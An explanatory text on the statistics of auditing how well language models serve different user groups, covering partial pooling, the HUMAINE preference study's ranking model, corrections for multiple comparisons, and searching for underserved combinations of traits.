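Suppose a model succeeds for 70% of users overall, and τ is 5 points. Two groups, one with 50 users and one with 2,000, both have a measured success rate of 50%. The standard errors below use the overall rate, because a rate estimated from only 50 users is imprecise.

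| | 50 users | 2,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 6.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Weight on the group's own mean (w) | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Separate estimate (95% interval) | 50% (37 to 63) | 50% (48 to 52) |
| Pooled estimate (95% interval) | 63% (55 to 70) | 51% (49 to 53) |

The auditor estimates τ from the data. If the measured rates of twenty groups of 50 users have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, their variance is 67. Sampling error accounts for 42 of that (6.5 squared), which leaves 25 for τ², so τ is 5. If sampling error accounted for all the variation, τ would be about zero and every group's estimate would equal the overall mean. With only a few groups, the estimate of τ is unreliable, and Bayesian analyses depend more heavily on a prior, a distribution of plausible values for τ that the analyst chooses before seeing the data.

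### Fewer false alarms, more missed failures

In a long list of groups, the lowest measured rate is usually below that group's true rate, because of chance. Among the twenty groups above, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 55%, but that group's true rate would average 64%. The pooled estimate corrects for this.

Suppose the auditor flags any group whose entire 95% interval lies below the overall rate of 70%. If all twenty groups truly have a 70% success rate, an auditor using separate estimates will flag at least one of them about 40% of the time. With pooled estimates and τ at 5 points, that falls to about 2%.

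When small groups are estimated separately, chance alone can make them appear to disagree. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of models whose order reversed between languages on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In the pair with the most disagreement, English speakers favored Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Chinese, Polish and Russian speakers favored Gemini. But the English result rested on only 54 comparisons between the two models, and the other three on 5, 17 and 10. If two models were equally good in all four languages, English speakers would disagree with all three other groups about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so if even a few dozen pairs were evenly matched, several would show this pattern by chance.

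Pooling makes it harder to detect small groups that the model really does fail. If a group of 50 has a true success rate of 50%, the auditor will flag it about 84% of the time using the separate estimate, but only about 44% of the time using the pooled one. On average, the pooled estimate will show a gap of 7 or 8 points instead of the true 20. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate across all the groups taken together, but the purpose of an audit is to find the exceptions, so the auditor should publish each group's own mean next to its pooled estimate.

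Pulling a small group's estimate toward a better target than the overall mean reduces the bias. If the group of 50 consists of second-language speakers over 65, and second-language speakers of all ages succeed 58% of the time, pulling the group's estimate toward 58% gives 55%, compared with 63% when the target is the overall mean. Herlihy and colleagues do this with a regression that includes every trait and every combination of traits, and penalizes large coefficients. The estimate for a combination then differs from what its separate traits predict only if the data support the difference.

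In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) measured how much it helps to pool toward a good target. They used datasets in which they knew every outcome and estimated the averages from a 10% sample. In one test, they divided PRISM's ratings into 63 combinations of chatbot and conversation type. For the quarter of combinations with the least precise estimates, estimating each one separately gave 95% intervals that averaged 15 points wide on the 100-point scale. Adding an AI judge's scores and features of the conversation narrowed the intervals to 12 points, and pooling as well narrowed them to 7. In the other test, on 34 types of benchmark task, pooling toward the overall mean barely reduced the error, and most of the improvement came from pooling toward better predictions. Kawano and colleagues caution that the method's assumptions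 matter most in the smallest groups, where a bell curve also describes sampling error least well.

### HUMAINE

HUMAINE, a study described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), applies partial pooling to users' preferences between chatbots. The researchers, who work at the research platform Prolific, used it to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants compared 28 unnamed models, two at a time. They chose their own topic and sent each message to both models at once, for at least three turns. The median conversation had six turns.

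Participants then chose a winner or declared a tie on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner.

The team set recruitment targets for 22 groups, or strata. Each country had strata for three age bands, four ethnic groups and the main political affiliations (three in the US and five in the UK). Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The strata overlap because everyone has an age, an ethnicity and usually a political affiliation.

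An algorithm chose the pairs of models to compare separately for each stratum. It favored closely matched pairs, which give the most information about the ranking. As a result, strong models were compared mostly with other strong models, so their raw win rates understate how good they are. The ranking has to come from a statistical model that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

### From votes to a ranking

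Petrova and colleagues use a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula described earlier by allowing ties and letting each chatbot's score vary with the rater's traits.

Each chatbot has a baseline skill, θ, on each dimension. It also has an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. For a particular rater, chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is

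η = (θ for A − θ for B) + (1/√3) × (A's three adjustments − B's three adjustments)

The factor 1/√3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The probabilities of the three possible votes are

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z

where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν, so that they sum to one. The tie parameter ν (nu) differs between dimensions. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust and safety but only 10% of the time on the overall winner.

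For example, suppose ν is 0.22 and A's baseline skill is 0.10 higher than B's. Age adjustments favor A by 0.17 among younger users and B by 0.17 among older ones, and the other adjustments are zero. For younger users η is about 0.20, so A wins 54% of the time, B wins 36%, and the rest are ties. For older users η is about zero, so A and B each win 45% of the time.

The model partially pools the adjustments by having all the age adjustments on a dimension share one τ. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, a plain-language account of the method, compares τ to a volume control. τ is large when preferences vary consistently with age, which allows large adjustments. Otherwise, τ is small and all the age adjustments shrink toward zero. Ethnicity and politics each have their own τ.

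The last step is census weighting, which is needed because HUMAINE oversampled the smaller groups. The team weights each chatbot's adjustments by the groups' census shares, averages them, and adds the scaled result to the chatbot's baseline skill. If a chatbot's age adjustments are +0.10, 0 and −0.10, and the three age bands make up 30%, 30% and 40% of adults, the weighted average is −0.01. Wu and Bodhwani warn that overlapping groups cannot be combined with a single set of population shares. HUMAINE avoids this problem by weighting age, ethnicity and politics separately, which works because its adjustments are additive.

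Survey researchers use the term "multilevel regression and poststratification" for this combination of partial pooling and census weighting. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes it as a standard way to estimate results for small subgroups from unrepresentative samples. The method cannot correct for traits that the model leaves out, which in HUMAINE include education and gender.

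### How far did the rankings move?

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. Petrova and colleagues measure disagreement between groups by rank shift, the average number of places by which a model's rank in one group differs from its overall rank. The rank shift was 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

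Petrova and colleagues' main example is Mistral's Magistral Medium, which ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 5th among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked 2nd and 10th in the same age groups. They conclude that a single leaderboard is insufficient. Prolific, describing an earlier stage of the study with 27 models, also reported that age mattered most, but judged the differences too small to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

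Ranks exaggerate small differences when models are nearly tied. Suppose the true win rates of 28 models are evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, so neighbors are 1.1 points apart. In a stratum with 2,200 comparisons, each model appears about 160 times, and its win rate has a standard error of about 4 points. If an auditor ranked the models separately in each stratum, chance would move the average model by roughly two and a half places, even if every group had identical preferences.

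HUMAINE's pooled estimates contain less noise than that, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the 2.8 places. The shifts for ethnicity and politics provide a rough check. The strata are all of similar size, so if noise were the main cause, all three shifts should be similar. The shift for age is about twice as large as the others, which is fairly good evidence that age matters more. The figure of 2.8 is still hard to interpret, because a larger τ means less shrinkage and so leaves more noise in the age rankings. Petrova and colleagues compare it with the shifts for ethnicity and politics, but not with the shift that chance would produce.

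The Magistral example is weaker evidence, since it is one striking case out of 28. The model's overall score was also so close to those of Grok 3 and Grok 4 that a small change could move it several places. However, it ranked lower among older users in both countries, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, 5th out of 28 is a good result, and pairwise data have no common zero point, so these rankings cannot show that any model serves older users badly.

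Ties also became more common with age, rising from 9.7% among the youngest users to 12.5% among the oldest, a difference of about four standard errors. But the algorithm chose pairs separately for each stratum, so older users may have seen more closely matched pairs. The model also uses the same tie parameter for all ages, so it cannot represent older users as less decisive in general.

A follow-up with data through June 2026, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, covers 51 models and groups them into statistical tiers so that readers don't take small differences in rank too seriously. It also reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. This is consistent with the rank shifts, because a small effect on individual votes can move a model several places. If 55% of one half of users prefer a model to its rival and 45% of the other half do, group membership explains 1% of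 the variation in votes. In the evenly spaced ranking above, 5 points is more than four places. Prolific makes the same argument about the middle of its leaderboard, where neighboring models split votes almost evenly. However, its 1% figure comes from how much raters wrote in their comments, so it doesn't directly measure how far groups differ in the models they prefer.

### Failures that the model would understate

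HUMAINE's model adds a separate adjustment for each trait, so it cannot represent a failure that affects only people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose three age bands and four ethnic groups form twelve equally large cells, and a chatbot wins 50% of its comparisons in eleven of them but only 30% among Hispanic users aged 55 and over. The best additive fit puts that cell at 40%, understating the shortfall by half. It also wrongly lowers estimates for other Hispanic users to 45% and for other older users to 47%. Partial pooling would shrink these differences further.

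Petrova and colleagues tested the additive assumption on tie rates by calculating how much of the variation between cells came from combinations of traits rather than from each trait separately. The share ranged from 7% for age and politics in the US to 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK, and they interpreted the higher figures as substantial interactions. But if the cells differed only by chance, combinations would account for 50% to 63% of the variation, depending on the size of the table, so none of the observed shares exceeds what chance would produce.

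The largest single deviation, 8.5 points, was also in the UK table for politics and ethnicity. One cell in that table, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations and so a standard error of about 6 points. The test therefore neither establishes nor rules out that combinations matter. Tie rates also don't measure which chatbot a group prefers, so a chatbot could serve one combination badly without changing the tie rates much.

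The team left combinations of traits out of the main model to keep it easy to interpret and to avoid fitting noise. Combinations of all three traits had a median of only 105 observations, which is a good reason not to estimate each one separately, but partial pooling is designed for such data. The model could include adjustments for pairs of traits, with their own τ, and these adjustments would shrink toward zero if the data didn't support them.

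The prior on τ, an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/12 (about 0.083), also favors small group differences. At that mean, a typical age effect changes the win rate between two evenly matched chatbots by about 3 percentage points. The prior gives τ only a 5% chance of exceeding 0.25, where a typical effect would be about 9 points. HUMAINE has enough votes to override this prior if many chatbots appeal differently to different ages.

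Pooling is more likely to hide an isolated failure, because all 28 chatbots share the same τ for age. If 27 of them suit every age about equally, τ will be small, and the model will treat a large deviation by the remaining one mostly as noise. With τ at 0.083 and about 160 comparisons per chatbot in a stratum, a chatbot's own result gets about a quarter of the weight. A chatbot that did 15 points worse with older users than with everyone else would appear to do only about 4 points worse.

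### What the released votes could settle

Outside researchers could check much of this, because Prolific has published the votes. According to Khalaf and colleagues, the dataset contains 174,000 votes on 33 models, and each record lists the two models, the winner, and the rater's age, country, ethnicity and politics.

The most useful check would be to shuffle the age labels at random among participants in the same country, refit the model and recalculate the rank shift. Repeating this a few hundred times would show how large a shift arises by chance. If shuffled labels typically gave a shift of 1 place and almost never gave 2.8, most of the reported shift would be real. A researcher could also fit the model to half the participants and test whether the same chatbots rise and fall with age in the other half. Refitting the model with a wider prior and with adjustments for pairs of traits would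 show how much the results depend on those choices. Reporting differences in expected win rate, with intervals, would be more informative than reporting ranks.

In a related test, Khalaf and colleagues used 80% of the votes to choose mixtures of models that would raise the lowest win rate of any ethnic group, and that group's win rate also improved on the other 20%. This suggests that some of the differences between ethnic groups are real. But a mixture also protects against picking a single model that did well by luck, which could explain part of the improvement.

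The votes are less useful for explaining why older users rank the chatbots differently. Participants chose their own topics, so the rankings may differ because older users ask about different things. The dataset includes machine-generated descriptions of the tasks, which would let a researcher compare age groups on similar tasks. But Prolific withholds the conversations so that developers cannot tune their models to them, so outsiders cannot read the answers that older users rejected.

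## Limiting false findings when many groups are compared

HUMAINE's 22 groups and five outcomes allow 110 comparisons between one group and everyone else. If an auditor tested all of them at the 5% level and the chatbots served every group equally well, the audit would still find an average of 5.5 false gaps. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹¹⁰, or 99.6%. Petrova and colleagues instead fitted a single pooled model, which helps prevent many of these false findings, but anyone with the released votes could run the 110 tests. Repeating them for each of the 28 chatbots would give 3,080 tests and about 154 false findings.

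In practice, such tests overlap because the same person belongs to several groups and usually prefers the same chatbot on several outcomes. Overlap doesn't change the average of 5.5 false findings, but it clusters them, so some audits have none and others have a dozen that seem to support each other.

### Aspirin and star signs

The classic demonstration comes from *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988), a trial of heart attack treatments that randomly assigned 17,187 patients to aspirin, a clot-dissolving drug, both or neither. Aspirin cut deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over the next five weeks from 11.8% to 9.4%. According to *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, from the website Testing Treatments, the editors of the *Lancet* wanted a table of results for different kinds of patient. The researchers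 agreed, provided that its first line compared patients by astrological sign.

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Change in odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | +9% |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 | −28% |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | −23% |

The counts by sign come from *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table by the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group. The table misprints 654 as 564.

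An interaction test would not have exposed the problem, because comparing Gemini and Libra with the other signs gives a p-value of about 0.002, apparently strong evidence that aspirin works differently for them. Nobody had a reason to single out those two signs before seeing the deaths, so the test should account for all 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve. Multiplying the p-value by 66 gives about 0.13, which is unremarkable.

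The ISIS-2 group found differences about as large for two medically plausible traits. Aspirin appeared not to help diabetics or people who had already had a heart attack. Other evidence supported neither finding, and the group suggested reading all its subgroup results mainly as a warning about such analyses. Withholding aspirin because of these results could have led to deaths, since the group estimated that a month of aspirin prevents about 25 deaths per thousand patients. The overall result was the best estimate of aspirin's effect on a Gemini, for the same reason that partial pooling pulls a small group's estimate toward the average.

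An earlier trial, ISIS-1, tested the heart drug atenolol. Deaths in the first two days fell by 71% among Leos and by an average of 24% among the other signs. When the analysts counted deaths over the first week instead, only Scorpios showed a significant benefit.

### One test can stand for many

An analyst who runs a single statistical test can have the same problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that the analyst may have chosen the test after seeing the data, and would have chosen another if the data had looked different. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on math questions about health care and Republicans to do better on ones about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either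 result would support the theory, and the researcher would run only the test that the data suggested.

Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value depends on data nobody saw. It is the probability of a result like the observed one across imaginary repetitions of the study, so calculating it correctly requires knowing what the analyst would have done in each repetition. If the analyst would always have reported the most striking of four unrelated outcomes, the false positive rate is 18.5%, even though the published report contains one test with a threshold of 5%.

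Gelman and Loken stress that this doesn't require dishonesty, since each choice can seem obvious given the data. They describe a study by Nosek, Spies and Motyl that found a large, statistically significant link between political attitudes and a perceptual judgment. Before publishing, the three researchers repeated the experiment with a fixed analysis and an estimated power of over 99%, and got a p-value of 0.59.

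A subgroup audit has at least seven such forks:

| Decision | Reasonable options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Age, education, first language, gender, religion, politics | 6 |
| Cut point | Three ways to divide the trait into groups | 3 |
| Outcome | Accuracy, refusals, ratings, task completion, preference | 5 |
| Judge | Human raters or either of two judge models | 3 |
| Prompt set | Users' own prompts or a shared set | 2 |
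| Baseline model | The previous release or the model before preference training | 2 |
| Exclusions | Nobody, hurried raters, or hurried raters and very short conversations | 3 |

Multiplying these out gives 3,240 possible analyses. Some make no sense, and most of the rest would give similar answers because they use data from the same users. Still, an auditor who can choose among them after seeing the data will often find a significant gap in at least one.

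Real studies allow similar numbers of analyses. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) identified nine decisions in one published study, whose options combined into 3,072 analyses with sometimes conflicting results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) notes that researchers rarely list such decisions.

A developer can use the same freedom to hide a gap by keeping only the version of the audit in which it disappears, a practice known as fairness hacking. *One Model Many Scores* (2023), a study of software that predicts who has public health coverage, found that choices about the evaluation alone could give the same model vastly different fairness scores.

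### Deciding before looking

The simplest remedy is a dated, public plan that settles every row of that table before the data come in. The plan should also predict the direction of each gap. This halves the number of false findings that could pass, because if the plan predicts that second-language speakers will do worse, a chance finding that they do better doesn't count as confirmation.

Medical researchers rarely meet this standard. Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012), in *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials*, examined 64 trials that claimed a subgroup effect on their main outcome. Researchers had clearly stated the hypothesis in advance in only 26 of these trials, and had correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 4.

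A plan can also reduce the number of tests. *KAISEN* names one measure of disparity as its main endpoint and reports the others only as description. If an audit of 22 groups did the same, it would have 22 tests instead of 110.

The drawback of planning analyses in advance is that a plan can't anticipate every finding. Gelman and Loken say that their own most important hypotheses came from looking at data, and that registering plans for public datasets they already know well would be nearly meaningless. An auditor who has read several papers on PRISM or HUMAINE is in the same position. However, a plan needn't forbid unplanned analyses. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of medical studies that combine patients' records from several trials, recommends only that reports clearly separate planned analyses from unplanned ones. An auditor who finds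 an unexpected gap can publish it as a lead for further study.

### Ten p-values, four answers

Suppose an audit compares each of ten groups with everyone else and gets these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

| Group | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language speakers | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | All four methods |
| Over 65 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | All but Bonferroni |
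| Left school early | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg, no correction |
| Screen-reader users | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg, no correction |
| New to chatbots | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | No correction |
| Rural | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | No correction |
| Religious | 0.09 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | None |
| Women | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | None |
| Parents | 0.47 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | None |
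| Left-handed | 0.83 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | None |

Without correction, the auditor flags the six groups with p-values below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The limit here is 0.005, so the audit flags only second-language speakers. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false flag, at 5% or less, however much the tests overlap. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) used the correction for nine tests on each model, with a limit of 0.05/9, or about 0.0056.

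Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It flags the over-65s as well, then stops at people who left school early, because their p-value of 0.016 is above the threshold of 0.0063. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never flags fewer groups, so an auditor has little reason to use Bonferroni's except that it extends easily to confidence intervals.

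The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false, counting an audit with no flags as zero. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroups. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and flags that group and every group above it. In the table, the last group to pass is screen-reader users, in fourth place. The p-value for people who left school early is above its limit of 0.015, but the procedure still flags them because a group below them passed.

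If no group is underserved, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of any false flag, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out. In that case the procedure protects as well as Bonferroni's does, but it becomes more lenient as the number of real gaps grows. Its guarantee is an average over many audits and doesn't identify which flags are false. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that in large samples the guarantee holds for groups that don't overlap. They prove the same for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no and the auditor compares each group with a known target.

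All these corrections reduce power, though less than in proportion to the number of tests. A comparison that would have 80% power if it were the only test has 50% power under Bonferroni with ten tests and 24% with 110. Restoring 80% power takes about 1.7 times as many users for ten tests and 2.4 times as many for 110.

The auditor also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track students' learning, corrected all 44 of its tests together. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) corrected separately within batches, for example keeping unrelated traits apart. Both approaches are defensible, but the choice can determine whether a finding passes. If the auditor above had put early school leavers in a batch with screen-reader users and rural users, the Bonferroni limit for three tests would have been 0.0167, and the early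 school leavers' p-value of 0.016 would have passed. The plan should therefore also specify which tests to correct together.

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Many audits flag a combination of traits, such as Muslim women, if the model's results for it are further from a reference point than its results for either trait alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM GerryMandering* that two separate effects can meet this condition by adding up. If a model rates women 3 points more anxious and Muslims 4 points more depressed, Muslim women end up 5 points from the reference (the square root of 3² + 4²) and are flagged, even though the traits don't interact.

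The researchers built 150 artificial datasets with 738 combinations each and no interactions. The usual rule, with a standard test that shuffles identity labels, flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset. Their method, which compares each combination with the sum of its parts and controls the family-wise error rate, flagged an average of 0.09. But when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire's scale, their method raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, well above its 5% target. The other published methods they tried did so in at least 73%.

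### Running every reasonable analysis

An auditor who cannot justify one analysis path over the others can run them all and publish the spread of results, an approach called multiverse analysis. Readers can then see whether a gap depends on the auditor's choices. For example, second-language speakers might trail by 3 to 8 points in nearly all of the 3,240 analyses, or they might trail only with one judge and one cut point.

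To get a p-value for the entire set of analyses, the auditor can shuffle the group labels, rerun the set, and repeat this a few hundred times to see how often chance produces an equally consistent gap. The share of analyses that reach significance is not a p-value, because they all use the same users, and a chance pattern among those users can affect every analysis.

This approach can hide a meaningful effect if it includes too many alternatives or poorly justified ones, as *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns. For example, if half the analyses rely on a judge that grades Hindi badly, they may hide a real gap for Hindi speakers. The list of forks will also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study by Breznau and colleagues in which independent teams submitted their own analyses. The choices that the organizers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained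 unexplained.

### How plausible was the gap to begin with?

Corrections for multiple comparisons treat all the groups in the table alike, although a gap for second-language speakers is much more plausible than one for left-handed people. A gap's plausibility, like the test's power, strongly affects how likely a significant result is to be real.

If 100 of 1,000 suspected gaps are real and power is 20%, auditors will find 20 of the real gaps and raise 45 false alarms, so only 31% of their significant results will be real. The share changes a lot with the starting assumption:

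| Share of suspected gaps that are real | Significant results that are real, 20% power | Significant results that are real, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |

*Audits as Evidence* (2019) makes the same point about audits for employer discrimination. If very few of the jobs involve discrimination, the vast majority of investigations based on ordinary significance tests will be false accusations.

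If 10% of the gaps tested are real and power is 20% at a significance threshold of 0.05, cutting the threshold to 0.005 raises the share of true findings from 31% to about 50%, but the auditors then find fewer than 5 of the 100 real gaps. Larger samples and better hypotheses are more useful. Experiments have already linked less fluent prompts to worse answers, for example, so a suspicion about second-language speakers starts with much more support than one that arises only because a group came top of a long list.

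Nobody knows the true starting share for language models, so these percentages are only a guide. An auditor can show how the conclusion changes across a few plausible starting shares.

### ICEMAN

Medical researchers have turned these concerns into a checklist. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, surveyed 150 publications, found 36 candidate criteria, and reduced them to five core questions for randomized trials. The instrument's name shortens to ICEMAN. Effect modification is another term for an interaction. The questions translate easily to model audits:

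| ICEMAN asks of a trial | An auditor can ask |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Did a dated plan name this group and say that the model would serve it worse? |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Has another audit found the same gap with different users or models? |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Does a test of the difference between groups, counting each person once, give a very low p-value? |
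| Did the researchers test few traits, or correct for the number? | How many traits, outcomes, judges and prompt sets did the auditor try, and did the analysis correct for them? |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut points? | Did the auditor analyze age or fluency as measured? |

Each question has four possible answers, from "definitely reduces credibility" to "definitely increases" it. For the interaction test, the boundaries between them are p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The user then gives an overall rating that roughly reflects the chance that the difference is real: very low (under 25%), low (25–50%), moderate (51–75%) or high (over 75%). The p-value counts no more than the other answers, so a very low one can't make a claim credible if all the other answers count against it.

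HUMAINE's finding that Magistral Medium ranks lower with older users would probably rate low, because Petrova and colleagues present it as a discovery and report no separate test of it. In its favor, they fixed the age bands when recruiting participants.

An audit also needs to check whether the outcome measures quality equally well in both groups, which trials with a hard outcome such as death can usually skip. A judge that scores responses lower because they are in Hindi could produce a gap that passes all five original questions. ICEMAN has an optional item for considerations like this.

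Schandelmaier and colleagues call the instrument's thresholds arbitrary and say that its experts disagreed about them. They also don't know how well the ratings predict which claims later studies would confirm, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, by Sherry and colleagues, covers 379 cancer trials that evaluated 4,148 subgroup effects. Only one trial corrected for the number of tests. If none of the effects had truly differed between subgroups and the researchers had run an interaction test for each, about 207 tests would have been significant by chance.

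Researchers in 55 of the trials made 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in different patients. Sherry and colleagues used ICEMAN to rate 25 of the claims as very low in credibility, 69 as low, 7 as moderate and none as high. For 78 claims, the researchers had tested more than ten traits without correction or had described the analysis as exploratory. Researchers ran about two more subgroup analyses on average in trials that missed their main goal than in trials that met it, as one would expect if some were looking for another positive result to report.

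The ratings give little reason to believe most of the claims. A low rating doesn't prove a claim false, though, and in some of the trials researchers may have run subgroup analyses only to check that results were consistent.

### How strict should an audit be?

Medicine's rules exist mainly to prevent false claims, and the case for strictness is strong. Sherry and colleagues describe a trial suggesting that adding radiation to chemotherapy helped stomach cancer patients whose disease had reached the lymph nodes. A second trial in such patients found no difference. A developer who acts on a false finding may similarly retrain a model to fix a problem that doesn't exist, and perhaps make it worse for other users. If the developer wrongly concludes that older users need simpler answers, many of them will get patronizing ones. A developer who has acted on several false findings may also ignore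 a real one.

The argument for leniency is that when an audit misses a real gap, the underserved group keeps getting bad answers and may never learn that others get better ones. Tests on small groups already have little statistical power, and correcting for 110 tests removes much of it. A strict correction also favors any developer who would prefer to find nothing. Cherian and Candès argue that wrongly flagging a group matters less than wrongly certifying that a model serves it adequately, so they allow more errors when flagging than when certifying.

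Cherian and Candès use the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had focused on how often it wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk. The two researchers searched combinations of race, sex and age, with a false discovery rate of 10%, and flagged nearly every group under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 points above average. This showed that the problem extended to young people in general.

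Excessive caution can do harm in medicine too. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* (Schandelmaier, Schmitt et al., 2020) discusses a trial in which the cancer drug panitumumab reduced the death rate by 22% in patients without certain mutations and appeared to raise it by 25% in patients with them (interaction p = 0.01). The trial report described the second group as showing a "lack of response", which could lead doctors to assume that the drug was harmless for those patients.

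Rahul and colleagues faced the same trade-off with language models. Their strict test of 738 combinations flagged an average of 3% of them across 13 models, but it missed an interaction between caste and social class because too few of the simulated people had the relevant combinations. A targeted test that changed only the simulated people's identities found the interaction in 12 of the 13 models.

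The disagreement is largely about costs, which *Audits as Evidence* makes explicit. In its model, an auditor should investigate when the probability that a case is real exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If missing an underserved group is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance that the gap is real is enough to pursue it, but the auditor should wait for a 90% chance if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. A significant result with a 31% chance of being real, as in the earlier example, is worth pursuing if missing a real gap is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

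How strict an auditor should be depends on what happens after a group is flagged. If a flag leads only to another study, false alarms do little harm and the auditor should be lenient. They do more harm if a flag leads to retraining or a public accusation. A claim that the model serves every group well deserves the most caution, because it ends the search for underserved groups. For these claims, Cherian and Candès calculate limits on every group's shortfall that have, for example, a 95% probability of all being correct at once.

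An auditor who can recruit more users can combine the two approaches by running a lenient screen and then a strict test on new people. Suppose an audit covers 110 separate groups, 10 of which are underserved by the same amount, and each group has enough users to give 50% power at the 5% level. The auditor follows up every group that does worse than the others with a p-value under 0.20. This screen catches seven or eight of the underserved groups, along with about 10 of the other 100.

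The auditor then recruits new users from those 17 or 18 groups, about four times as many per group as before, and applies the Bonferroni correction to this short list. With 80% power in the second round, the audit confirms about 6 of the 10 real gaps, with at most a 5% chance of any false finding. A single round with the same total number of users would find only one or two of the gaps with Bonferroni applied to all 110 groups, and about two with Benjamini–Hochberg.

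Screening groups and then running a strict second test still misses four in ten real gaps, so a group that the screen doesn't flag may still be underserved. The second test also requires new users. If a group is so rare that the auditor has already recruited everyone available, the auditor can't run that test and should publish the flag as a suspicion, along with the number of groups screened.

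## Searching for groups nobody named in advance

Most of the tests so far compare groups that the auditor has already listed. If the list contains only single traits, it can miss a badly served group completely, as in this invented audit of 3,700 users:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language speakers | 69% of 3,000 | 80% of 300 | 70% of 3,300 |
| Second-language speakers | 80% of 300 | 40% of 100 | 70% of 400 |
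| All users | 70% of 3,300 | 70% of 400 | 70% of 3,700 |

The model succeeds for 70% of users in each age group and each language group, but for only 40% of second-language speakers aged 65 and over.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In their extreme example, a classifier accepts only Black men and White women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women. Real cases are milder, but a follow-up by Kearns and colleagues found them to be common, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Standard fairness methods often equalized results on single traits but left large gaps between combinations of traits.

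Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. A group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait, so ten yes-or-no traits produce 59,048 groups besides "everyone", and thirty produce about 200 trillion. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-served combination is as hard as a prediction problem that no fast method can be expected to solve in every case. Their proof also suggests a practical approach, because software that predicts well on a particular dataset can also search it for underserved groups. The auditor uses the software to predict, from traits alone, which users the model will fail. The users with the highest predicted failure rates become a candidate group.

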